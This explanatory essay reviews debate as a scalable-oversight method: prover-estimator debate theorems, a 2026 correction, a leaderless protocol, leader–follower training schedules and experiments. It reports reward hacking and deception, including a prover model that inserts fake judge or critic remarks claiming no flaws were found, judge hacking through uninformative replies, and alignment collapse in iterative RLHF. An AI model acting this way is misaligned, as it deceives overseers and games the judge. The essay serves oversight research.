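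Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The assumption still stands in December 2026, but people trust it less than they did. In late November there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that neither company had published one and that new factoring results from Google fell short of polynomial time. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* recounts that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit challenge (a number of about 270 digits) in some ten days, using thousands of chips. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the systems affected. A fast factoring algorithm would spoil this example, but it wouldn't help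 with the physics arguments, and the theorems about prover-estimator debate don't assume that factoring is hard.

Doubly-efficient debate, the group's earlier protocol, avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work in their 2024 slides on that protocol.

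### How a debate runs

In prover-estimator debate, Bob (the estimator) says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice (the prover) has to show where his estimates are wrong. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in her argument. If neither of them can locate it, Alice can't reliably show that his estimates are wrong, so she gains nothing from obfuscation.

A debate of depth d has these steps:

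1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also determines his probability for each subclaim.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles which subclaims count as true for the moment, and an agreed rule works out whether the original claim would then be true. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
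5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until there have been d rounds.
6. Alice names a direction once more, and the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

Suppose Bob assigned probability p to a claim, and the draw or the judge then sets it to true (z = 1) or false (z = 0). If Alice said "too low", she receives that round's stake times (z − p). If she said "too high", she receives the stake times (p − z), and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. The stakes grow by a factor ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive Alice's arguments are to small errors. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the stakes are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and then 1 for the judge's verdict. Alice also gets an opening reward that averages 1/16 of the probability Bob gave her answer, and Bob's total reward is the negative of hers.

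For example, suppose Alice correctly answers yes and splits each claim into two halves that both have to be true. Bob wants to deny her answer, so he gives it a probability of only 0.4. To look consistent, he then says that each half has a 0.3 chance of being false and that they are never false together, which again makes the whole claim 40% likely. He keeps halving his error in this way:

| Stage | Bob's latest probability | Stake | Alice's average reward |
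|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.4 | 1/16 | 0.025 |
| Round 1 | 0.7 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0.85 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0.925 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Judge | 0.925 | 1 | 0.075 |

Alice receives 0.1 in total. If Bob had been honest from the start, she would have received only the opening 1/16, or 0.0625. Each time Bob spreads his error over two subclaims, the error halves but the stake doubles, so he gains nothing. Giving up the lie early doesn't help him either, because if he admits in round 1 that both halves are certainly true, Alice receives 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.075 in that round.

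The same calculation works for any depth. If Bob's opening probability is wrong by e, an honest Alice who always pursues his worst estimate gets at least

(1 + (ρ − 1)e)/ρᵈ⁺¹.

This is smallest when e = 0, so Bob does best against her by being honest.

### Stable arguments and the 2026 correction

The calculation depends on how far Bob can shift a claim's probability by making small errors about its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each of Bob's subclaim probabilities leads to an error of at most ρε in the probability they imply for the main claim.

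Suppose Alice claims that a drug works because more than half of sixty studies found it effective, and forty of them really did. If Bob's probability for each of the forty is off by 0.05, then when results are drawn at random using his probabilities, an average of two of the forty come out negative. The majority is lost only if at least ten come out negative. This happens in at most 20% of draws, because ten negative results in a fifth of draws already make an average of two. An error of 0.05 can grow to at most 0.2, which is four times as large, so ρ is 4.

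Now suppose that an argument needs all sixty of its steps to be true. Bob can say that exactly one step is false, and that it's equally likely to be any of them. Each estimate is then off by only 1/60, yet together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. Here ρ is 60. Mathematical proofs tend to have this structure, and so does Alice's false argument about factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some correct arguments like this, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. As a remedy, they consider asking for machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for fuzzier evidence.

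The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 revision includes the correction. The old definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, which are his probabilities for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The new definition limits only his marginal errors, the error for each subclaim taken by itself.

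In the drug example, Bob could say that there is a 20% chance that ten of the forty positive studies, picked at random, are all wrong. His probability for each study is off by only 0.05, but because his errors come together, he overturns the majority in one draw out of five. The old definition doesn't cover this Bob, because once one study turns out to be wrong, his probability that any other given study is wrong jumps to 23%. It covers only a Bob whose errors stay within 0.05 no matter which earlier studies turned out to be wrong. That Bob overturns the majority about once in 50,000 draws, so the old definition made the argument look almost immune to Bob's errors.

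The correction also raised ρ from 1/2 to at least 1. The preprint assumed stability with ρ = 1/2, so errors had to shrink on the way up from subclaims to claim. This is impossible with marginal errors, since Bob can always say there is a chance ε that every subclaim is the opposite of what it really is. The stakes now have to grow at least as fast as Bob can shrink his errors, which is why the opening reward for a correct answer is so small compared with the final stake.

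### What each debater can guarantee

In the paper, Alice's payoff is V and Bob's is −V. Since f is Bob's payoff, f = −V, so when an honest Alice earns 1/16, f = −1/16.

The first guarantee, completeness, is for Alice. Suppose she can find a stable argument for the correct answer and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Then she has an honest policy x° with

f(x°, y) ≤ −1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for every y.

No estimator, even one with unlimited computing power, can push the prover below the honest payoff. The prover needs a stable argument for only one way of approaching the question.

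The second guarantee, soundness, is for Bob. For every x, honest or not, there is some y of limited size with

f(x, y) ≥ −a(x)/ρᵈ⁺¹ − η,

where a(x) is the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly and η is a small allowance. Bob can make η smaller by using more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an Alice who is right 60% of the time can be held to 0.0375 plus η, compared with 0.0625 for one who is always right. This doesn't require Alice's arguments to be stable, so a liar gains nothing by choosing a fragile one.

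Completeness lets an honest prover, Alice, commit to a policy without knowing anything about the estimator, Bob. Soundness helps Bob only once he knows Alice's policy, because each of her policies may need a different response. If Bob committed first, Alice could still secure the honest payoff, but she might do better by lying in ways that his policy handles badly.

### How the proof builds Bob

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and starts with a Bob who gives equal probability to every combination of answers. It then searches for a test that distinguishes Bob's probabilities from the truth. A test is a small computation that can consult Alice. For example, if Bob gives 0.8 to a large group of subclaims and Alice says "too high" mostly for the false ones, her choices contain information that his probabilities lack.

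Whenever a test succeeds by an average of at least δ over the questions, the proof shifts Bob's probabilities slightly toward making that test fail and builds the test into his policy. A standard theorem about online gradient descent limits the number of these shifts to the order of 2^q/δ², after which no test succeeds by that margin. Alice can then gain at most 2δ on average from any round, because a policy that gained more would itself be a successful test.

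Bob therefore consists largely of calls to Alice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the construction as repeatedly playing her against herself. Alice also writes the subclaims he has to estimate and chooses which to pursue. If her policy changes, she may write different subclaims, find different errors, and easily exploit probabilities that the old Alice couldn't. Bob would then have to be constructed again, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues make him the follower. They prove that he can succeed when he goes second, but not that he would lose if he went first.

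Probabilities of this kind are enough to defeat a simple obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0, so Alice gets no opening reward. He then gives each subclaim a 0.1 chance of being false. If Alice picks one and repeats the split twice, hiding any flaw among ten new subclaims each time, the last subclaim she picks has a 0.001 chance of being false, so Bob gives it a probability of 0.999. Alice can say this is too low, because the subclaim is almost certainly true. But she then gains 0.001 in 999 out of 1,000 debates and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

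The construction lets Bob use all of Alice's abilities. If Alice is a stronger model, or knows things Bob can't find out, she may be able to recognise false subclaims that he can't. The soundness theorem doesn't cover this case.

### How exact the equilibrium has to be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two guarantees into a theorem about approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can complete, and the equilibrium is accurate to within α < ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, she gives the wrong answer to less than a 5ε fraction of the questions (4ε in the preprint).

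The proof is short. Write P = 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for the honest payoff, and suppose that Alice is wrong on a fraction γ of questions. Some Bob could hold her to (1 − γ)P + η. The actual Bob is within α of the best one, so she gets at most (1 − γ)P + η + α. An honest policy would have earned her at least (1 − 2ε)P, where 2ε allows for the few questions without a suitable argument. Since her own choice is within α of the best,

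(1 − 2ε)P ≤ (1 − γ)P + η + 2α,

and therefore

γ ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)/P.

Setting η = εP and keeping α below εP gives γ < 5ε.

With ε = 0.01, the theorem promises an error rate below 5%. At depth three, this requires a very exact equilibrium. The last two columns show what the same inequality gives if training misses the target:

| ρ | Honest payoff P | α must be below | Error bound if α = 0.001 | Error bound if α = 0.01 |
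|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/16 | about 0.0006 | 6.2% | 35% |
| 4 | 1/256 | about 0.00004 | 54.2% | none |

With an α of 0.01, which would be impressive in most games, Alice can still be wrong on a third of questions when ρ is 2, and nothing is guaranteed when ρ is 4. Each extra level of depth divides the permitted α by ρ.

Checking that training had come this close would also take many debates. The final stake is 1, so the payoff from a single debate can swing by far more than the honest payoff. If the payoff had a standard deviation of only 0.1 across debates, measuring its average with a standard error of 0.0006 would take about 25,000 debates. For the tolerance at ρ = 4, it would take about 6.5 million.

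Even so, this is much better than ordinary recursive debate when Bob can't find the flaw. He would have to pick subclaims at random, and with sixty studies at each of three levels, he might catch a single hidden flaw once in 216,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the gap between honesty and constant lying depends on ρ rather than the number of subclaims. For ρ = 4, the gap is 1/256 minus the allowance η.

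### From a Bob who exists to a Bob who learns

Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice trains against something close to his best response. They don't say how many times. The inequality for γ supports this advice because one of its two α terms is Bob's shortfall from his best response. With ρ = 2, a shortfall of 0.01 adds 16 percentage points to the error rate that the theorem allows, even if Alice plays perfectly. They also suggest ways to get probabilities from a language model, such as sampling several answers or reading the probabilities it gives to the possible words of the answer.

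But extra updates can't carry out the construction in the proof. Each of its steps compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the algorithm "cannot be run" because finding those answers would take exponential computation. The proof uses gradient descent only to show that a Bob of limited size exists. A Bob in training has to learn from the payoffs of actual debates, which show whether his probabilities agree from one round to the next and, at the end, whether he was right about one small subclaim.

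The promised Bob may also be very large. Leaving out constant factors, his size is

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. For ρ = 2, with each claim split into two halves over three levels and ε = 0.01, this comes to about three billion times n, and he may call on Alice at every step. A debate that small has only eight basic questions at the bottom, so it would be far easier to check them all. With sixty studies, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁵⁴. The paper treats q as a fixed small number, which makes the growth with n look much better, and a neural network could do well with far less. But nothing in the theorem tells us that it would.

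The theorem also assumes that Bob is close to the best policy within the permitted size, but gradient training can be expected to find, at best, a local minimax point. If only a very different policy would let Bob expose Alice's lies, training him ten times as often might not find it.

A developer also couldn't tell from Alice's payoff that training had worked. Suppose Bob is untrained and assigns probability 0.5 to every claim. Alice can lie about the original question, steer the debate towards a simple subclaim she is sure of, and correctly say that 0.5 is too low. She receives 0.5 from the judge's verdict, which is eight times the honest payoff of 1/16 when ρ = 2. Her opening reward is the same whichever answer she gives. At this stage she is learning to exploit Bob's poor estimates, and her reward hardly depends on whether her answer is true. A payoff close to 1/16 is evidence of honesty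 only if Bob is already close to his best response.

All of this assumes the judge's final verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues studied how wrong verdicts affect debaters who are still learning, in a simpler model where the judge only says yes or no. They construct problems that debaters can learn while making m mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to m × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels eventually add little more than k mistakes. Their debaters don't give probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly to prover-estimator debate, but it suggests that a small error rate in the judge could do much more damage during training than the same error rate in ordinary labels.

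### A protocol that doesn't need a leader

Three months after the correction, four of the six authors published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol that covers the same class of problems but doesn't depend on commitment order. The paper shows that the corrected notion of stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists already used to study how many parts of an untrusted proof a randomised checker has to read. This equivalence makes Bob's job much simpler.

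In the new protocol, Alice must say whether each of her subclaims is true. Bob first calculates how sensitive her argument is, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds the permitted limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there until the judge can settle it. If Alice claims that 40 of 60 studies found the drug effective, when most found the opposite, at least ten of the 40 must be misreported. Bob picks one of these with probability at least 1/4. Over three levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/64. If she instead claims a bare majority of 31 studies, a single wrong one would overturn her conclusion, and she loses because her argument is too sensitive.

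An honest Alice with stable arguments always wins, and Bob's method works against any dishonest Alice. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even how likely each is to be false. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning each does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training much more stable than aiming for a Stackelberg equilibrium. An ordinary, untrained program could even play Bob, which would remove the need to choose which debater learns faster. The result also holds for every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average.

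The reward for honesty is still weak, because a liar may lose only one debate in ρᵈ. To catch a lie with 95% probability at depth three, the developer would need to run 23 debates if ρ is 2 and 191 if ρ is 4. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box it can only query. Both protocols also need an agreed rule for combining the subclaims that is precise enough for a program to apply. A majority vote over studies is such a rule, but most arguments in ordinary language don't have one.

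## How can one language model be trained faster than its opponent?

A developer can make Bob learn faster by giving him larger steps, more steps or more of the training data. If both debaters use the same weights, each of these also changes Alice. Researchers have trained language models as leaders and followers in games that resemble debate, but none of their experiments shows that a faster follower produces a better leader.

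### Larger steps, more steps or more data

Giving Bob a higher learning rate takes no extra computation, because both debaters can learn from the same debates. The alternative is to update Bob several times for each of Alice's updates, which has almost the same effect when the steps are small. In the miniature debate with f = −x² + 5xy − y², Bob's best response to x = 0.1 is y = 0.25. Starting from y = 0, he reaches 0.024 after five steps at a rate of 0.01, and 0.025 after one step at 0.05. With larger steps, the two methods give different results. Five steps at 0.3 take him to 0.247, but one step at 1.5 takes him to 0.75, three times the best response, because he calculates the slope only once.

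Several small updates are also less affected by noisy verdicts than one large update. If each update uses a new batch of debates, five small steps have about 2.2 times (√5) as much random error as one small step, while a single step five times as large has five times as much.

Another option is to give Bob a larger share of a fixed batch, such as 320 of 384 samples instead of half. If the training code averages over the whole batch, his gradient counts five times as much as Alice's. If the code averages over each role separately, the two gradients count equally and only the noise changes. Either way, Alice's gradient becomes about 1.7 times noisier relative to its size, because she has 64 samples instead of 192.

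The developer could also train Bob almost to convergence before every Alice update. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes this arrangement for a language model and the reward model that scores its answers. The two then approximately play a Stackelberg game. But nobody knows in advance how many updates Bob needs to get close to convergence.

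*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed ratio. Both learning rates shrink during training, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's grows without limit. Here the leader is the part of a single reinforcement-learning agent that estimates the value of actions, and the follower is the part that encodes what the agent observes. In debate, such a schedule would eventually pass any finite stability threshold without anyone having to calculate it, but Alice might hardly be learning by then.

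### What five Bob updates cost

Suppose Bob gets five updates for each of Alice's, in line with the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Training a debate in which Alice leads could then go as follows:

1. Freeze Alice. Run 64 debates, have the judge score them, and update Bob from his own statements.
2. Repeat with new debates until Bob has had five updates.
3. Freeze Bob, run another 64 debates, and update Alice from her own statements.
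4. Return to step 1. Every so often, train a copy of Bob for much longer against the frozen Alice. If the copy does much better than Bob, five updates weren't enough.

The developer can save some debates by reusing Bob's fifth batch for Alice's update. She hasn't changed since those debates took place, so they still give her a valid slope, although against the Bob from just before his last update. Leaving out the occasional long check, the costs are:

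| Schedule | Debates per Alice update | Debates for 500 Alice updates | Alice updates from 32,000 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both update together | 64 | 32,000 | 500 |
| Five to one, reusing the last batch | 320 | 160,000 | 100 |
| Five to one, all new debates | 384 | 192,000 | 83 |

If the judge votes eight times per debate, as in the mathematics debates, 500 Alice updates require 256,000 votes when both debaters update together and about 1.5 million under the schedule that uses the most votes. Gradient computation only triples, from two updates per round to six.

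When Alice speaks only once, at the start, much of this extra computation is avoidable, because Bob can write new critiques of the same solutions while she is frozen. Suppose a solution takes 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and a critique takes 400. Writing every debate from scratch takes six times as many tokens as updating both debaters together. Using one set of solutions for all of Bob's updates and a new set for Alice's reduces this to about 2.4 times as many. The judge still has to read six times as many debates, and Bob may learn the particular mistakes in those 64 solutions instead of how to find mistakes. Reusing solutions saves much less in prover-estimator debate, where Alice speaks again after each of Bob's estimates.

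In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) reuse each of the leader's answers within a single update. For each of four prompts, the leader writes four answers, and the follower writes four replies to each answer. The follower therefore learns from 64 replies to only 16 answers, and the leader's score for each answer is an average over four replies. By their formula, each update takes 560 network evaluations, 320 of them by the five models that score the results. In debate, too, the judge could easily account for the largest share of the computation.

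### When the debaters share their weights

In the mathematics debates, one model plays both Alice and Bob under different prompts. The debaters share one set of weights, so the developer can't simply give each its own learning rate, and updating Bob five times in a row also changes Alice. The developer could have a saved copy of the model play Alice while Bob trains, but Alice's training would then start from weights that Bob's training has changed.

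*WeAct* (2026), which trains agents to switch between skills, gives a simple formula for this side effect. If gA and gB are the gradients of Alice's and Bob's losses, a small step of size η for Bob changes Alice's loss by about

−η gA · gB.

Bob's step also makes the model better at being Alice when their gradients point in similar directions, and worse when they point in opposing directions. Suppose the gradients are equally long and Bob's is weighted five times as heavily. If they are at right angles, Alice improves at the intended rate. With a cosine similarity of 0.2 (where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), she improves twice as fast as intended, and at −0.2 she doesn't improve at all.

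A shared weight can even reverse the effect of the speed ratio. Suppose that in the miniature debate one number, s, has to serve as both x and y. A positive s then makes Alice lean towards lie 1 and prepares Bob to refute it. Alice's part of the update is −3ηs and Bob's is 3τηs, so each step multiplies s by

1 + 3η(τ − 1).

With τ = 4 and η = 0.01, s grows by 9% per step and goes from 0.1 to 1 in 27 steps. The same ratio made the debaters honest again when they had separate weights. If s instead prepared Bob for the opposite lie, so that y = −s, each step would multiply s by 0.79 and Alice would become honest. So whether a faster Bob helps depends on how the shared weights connect the two roles, which nobody knows for a language model.

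Giving Alice and Bob different prompts doesn't keep their updates to the shared weights separate. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured gradients in two Llama models trained on several formulations of a prompt at once. It reports that the formulations pulled the weights in competing directions, most of all in the early layers, where the gradients' cosine similarity was 0.266 lower than in the last layers. Alice and Bob have different tasks as well as different prompts, but their gradients could still agree in places, since both have to understand the same mathematics.

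Separate adapters are the most practical solution. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. With LoRA, the usual kind, a rank-32 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 1.6% as many weights as the matrix itself. If Alice and Bob have separate adapters, they can have different learning rates and numbers of updates, and training one leaves the other's adapter unchanged. But a skill that one debater learns no longer carries over to the other.

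Researchers already use adapters in this way. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains a web agent against an attacker who plants malicious instructions, with a separate adapter for each role. Each new round of training for a role starts with a fresh optimiser, so momentum from earlier rounds doesn't carry over. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) swaps adapters on shared, compressed base models, which lets several agents run on hardware that would normally hold only one full-precision model, though those agents discuss questions without competing for a verdict. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), finds that some researchers use separate models to train for attack and defence, while others alternate the roles within one model.

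### A model that improves on its own answers

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) trained a leader and a follower that share weights. The leader answers a prompt. The follower reads the prompt, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve on that answer, then writes its own. A scoring system compares the two answers on five qualities, such as correctness and brevity, and p is the fraction of these qualities on which the leader's answer wins. The leader is trained to raise p and the follower to lower it.

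In the basic algorithm, each player has a policy and a learning rate of its own, and the follower's rate is higher. Training two large models at once would have taken too much memory, so Pásztor and colleagues used one model and multiplied the follower's part of the loss by a number m:

loss = −p log P(leader's answer) + m p log P(follower's answer).

Here P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the formula leaves out the penalties for drifting from the original model. Each update samples an answer from each role, computes p, and takes one gradient descent step on this loss.

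The multiplier m doesn't work quite like a ratio of learning rates, because training used AdamW, a version of Adam, which largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient. Suppose the optimiser keeps the length of each step constant, and the two roles' gradients are equally long and at right angles. Raising m from 1 to 5 then shrinks the leader's part of the step by a factor of 3.6 and enlarges the follower's by a factor of only 1.4. The follower becomes relatively faster mainly because the leader slows down.

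Pásztor and colleagues tested several values of m on two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. The scores show how often the preference system favoured each role's answers over those of the original model on held-out prompts:

| Model size (parameters) | m | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1 | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| 0.5 billion | 5 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 billion | 10 | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
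| 1.5 billion | 2 | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 77.1% | 80.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 4 | 73.6% | 80.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 5 | 72.0% | 81.8% |

In the smaller model, raising m from 1 to 5 helped the follower and hurt the leader, and raising it to 10 hurt both. A good Stackelberg leader may do worse against a weak opponent in order to do better against a strong one, so the leader's worse results may not be a bad sign for debate, where Alice is the leader and the model that a company would deploy. A more relevant test would train a new follower against each finished leader and compare how much the leaders lose, but Pásztor and colleagues don't report one.

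The larger model's high scores at m = 1 are misleading, because at that setting it learned to answer every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, which the preference system rated highly. Equal weighting thus led to something close to judge hacking, while the higher settings scored much lower on the same flawed measure. With one score per setting and no error bars, it is hard to tell whether m made the difference, and the dip at m = 2 suggests that chance played a large part.

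They used m = 5 and the smaller model for their main comparison. After 1,000 updates, the follower's answers beat the leader's 60.5% of the time. The follower could also improve on answers from models it hadn't trained with, which suggests that it had learned more than the weaknesses specific to the leader. In a separate run with an eight-billion-parameter model, the leader's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 8.8% to 35.0%, and the follower's answers reached 44.6%. But the follower was worse than the original model at obeying explicit instructions, scoring 61.9% against 67.5%. That run took about 1,300 GPU-hours, and the smaller experiments took about 4,000, including the search for good settings.

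These results show that one set of weights can learn both roles and still produce a useful follower. They are weaker evidence about Bob, who has to persuade a judge that an answer is wrong. In this setup, the follower can win by writing a better answer without finding a mistake in the leader's, and the leader has no chance to defend its answer.

### A follower that looks for a judge's mistakes

Formenti and colleagues trained the leader and follower separately, so their speed ratio is an actual ratio of learning rates. They wanted to find errors in preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer, and trained five such models on different data. The leader answers a prompt and the follower writes an alternative. The payoff is how much the five models disagree about which answer is better. The follower is trained to increase this disagreement and the leader to reduce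 it.

Both players started as Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The leader's learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶ and the follower's was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 2.5. Early runs were often unstable, and the usual remedy of raising the learning rates gradually didn't help, so Formenti and colleagues raised the ratio gradually too. Over the first 50 of 500 updates, the leader's rate rose from 10⁻⁶ to its target while the ratio rose from 1 to 2.5. Halfway through, the leader's rate was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the follower's was 1.75 times that, about 7.9 × 10⁻⁶.

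In the simplified version of the game used for the analysis, a player's speed is its learning rate multiplied by the strength of its penalty for drifting from the original model. A follower with a learning rate 2.5 times the leader's would still be slower if its penalty were one-third as strong. In the actual runs, the two penalties were equal.

After training, 33.7% of the answer pairs caused as much disagreement as the top 10% had before. To check whether the preference models were wrong about these pairs, Formenti and colleagues used another language model in place of human raters. The share of pairs with a wrong verdict fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, but the share with both a wrong verdict and high disagreement rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Training therefore made errors easier to find by looking for disagreement.

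They also tried follower rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, which would give ratios of 3.75 and 6.25 with the final leader rate. They picked the lowest of the three rates after considering stability and the amount of disagreement, but published no results for the other two. They also didn't test equal rates, so the experiment can't show that a faster follower was necessary.

Formenti and colleagues also compared a follower trained against a fixed leader with one whose leader kept learning. The first satisfied every instruction in 28.3% of test prompts, and the second in 35.1%. They suspect that a fixed leader lets the follower exploit quirks in its answers. Bob could do the same if Alice stays frozen for too long. However, the comparison measured how often the followers obeyed instructions, not how well they found errors, which would matter more for debate.

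If the players can use any policy, neither of these games requires a particular player to commit first. Formenti and colleagues prove this for their game. Training the follower faster gives the leader more accurate scores, but it doesn't correct a disadvantage of committing first.

### What Alice misses when the rewards don't add up

In a zero-sum game, Alice can ignore how her changes will affect Bob's training, as long as he is at his best response. Gauthier and colleagues study a case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) where ignoring this kind of effect does harm. In RLHF, a language model is trained to give answers that score highly under a reward model, which predicts human preferences. When developers keep retraining the reward model on the language model's latest answers, the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower.

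Ordinary training leaves out the look-ahead term, which here accounts for how the language model's current answers will later change the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues call it the steering term. It usually isn't zero, because the reward model is trained to predict preferences accurately, not to give the language model low rewards.

They call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers strengthens the errors that made it overrate them. In their small simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. In the main simulation, the stand-in for the language model also took 15 steps before each round of reward-model training, so a slow follower may have contributed to the collapse.

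Calculating the steering term exactly takes too much computation for large models, so the experiments used two approximations on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At each of 500 iterations, the model wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest score. The first approximation lowers the score of an answer that the reward model overrates, treating another model's preferences as correct. The second estimates the overrating from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two versions. On 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, the first approximation beat ordinary training 63.2% of the time and the second 54.6%, excluding ties.

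In the first result, the approximation had access to the true preferences when choosing answers and ordinary training didn't, so this extra information could explain much of the gain. The second result comes from a fairer test, but the advantage is small, and 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties.

This failure is most relevant to debate if a developer retrains the judge on recent debates. The judge would then be a follower that tries to be accurate, and both debaters could benefit from steering its errors. This can't happen in the mathematics debates because their judge never changes. Between Alice and Bob, the steering term could matter if the length penalty applies only to Bob.

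Suppose Bob loses 0.001 of his reward for every word he writes, and Alice doesn't receive what he loses. At his best length, one more word would win him another 0.001 of the judge's votes. If Alice starts writing convoluted solutions that are harder to criticise, further training may teach Bob to write 50 fewer words, which would gain her about 0.05 of the votes. Her ordinary gradient doesn't include this gain, but the steering term does, so adding the term would give her another reason to be convoluted. Adding it could therefore make Alice either more or less honest, depending on the penalty.

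Penalties for drifting from the original model raise the same issue. Formenti and colleagues include the follower's penalty in the leader's payoff, which keeps the game zero-sum. Pásztor and colleagues do so in their theory but leave it out of the loss they use for language models.

The developer could keep the debaters' total reward constant by giving Alice whatever Bob loses to the length penalty, but she would then gain by provoking long critiques. A hard word limit is simpler, since it restricts what Bob can say without changing how the debaters divide the reward. A penalty for breaking the required format is mostly harmless once Bob has learned the format, because he almost never incurs it.

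## What have experiments with trained debaters shown about the balance between the two sides?

In two experiments that gave Alice and Bob equal amounts of training, Bob learned to win by fooling the judge. In one of them, limiting how many words Bob could write largely fixed this. None of the main studies varied how many updates Bob gets for each of Alice's, so they don't test the advice to train him faster than Alice. They do include a Bob who doesn't learn at all, and they give some idea of how good a critic Bob has to be.

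### Early experiments with matching roles

The first researchers to train language models for debate gave both debaters the same task. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes models that learned through self-play to argue for one of two answers to a reading-comprehension question. Half of the time, a debater had to defend the wrong answer. The judge was also a model, trained on questions whose answers the researchers knew.

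Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept much of this format in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters could read a whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. They trained the debaters with a version of direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of statements and makes the preferred one more likely. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a team member reported that the judge became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. They found no such improvement with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

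Balance is hardly an issue in this design, because whatever the model learns helps it on either side. It becomes an issue when Alice writes the answer and Bob only attacks it, because they then need different skills, and one may be much easier to learn than the other.

### Debate compared with training Alice alone

Kenton and colleagues ran their mathematics debates to see whether Bob could stop Alice from exploiting the judge. The debaters shared a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the run.

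One experiment compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge scored Alice's solutions without seeing a critique. In the other, an automatic checker rewarded her for correct final answers, which gives a rough ceiling for what a judge could achieve. Her best accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the checker, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the checker.

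A gain of two points is modest, but debate also prevented the decline after the baseline's peak. As baseline training continued, the judge rated Alice's solutions higher while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. In a problem about the order in which a secretary types letters, she wrote that Bob couldn't find any flaws, although Bob took no part in that run. The judge accepted her answer, which was wrong because she had assumed that the last letter would arrive before the secretary typed anything else after lunch.

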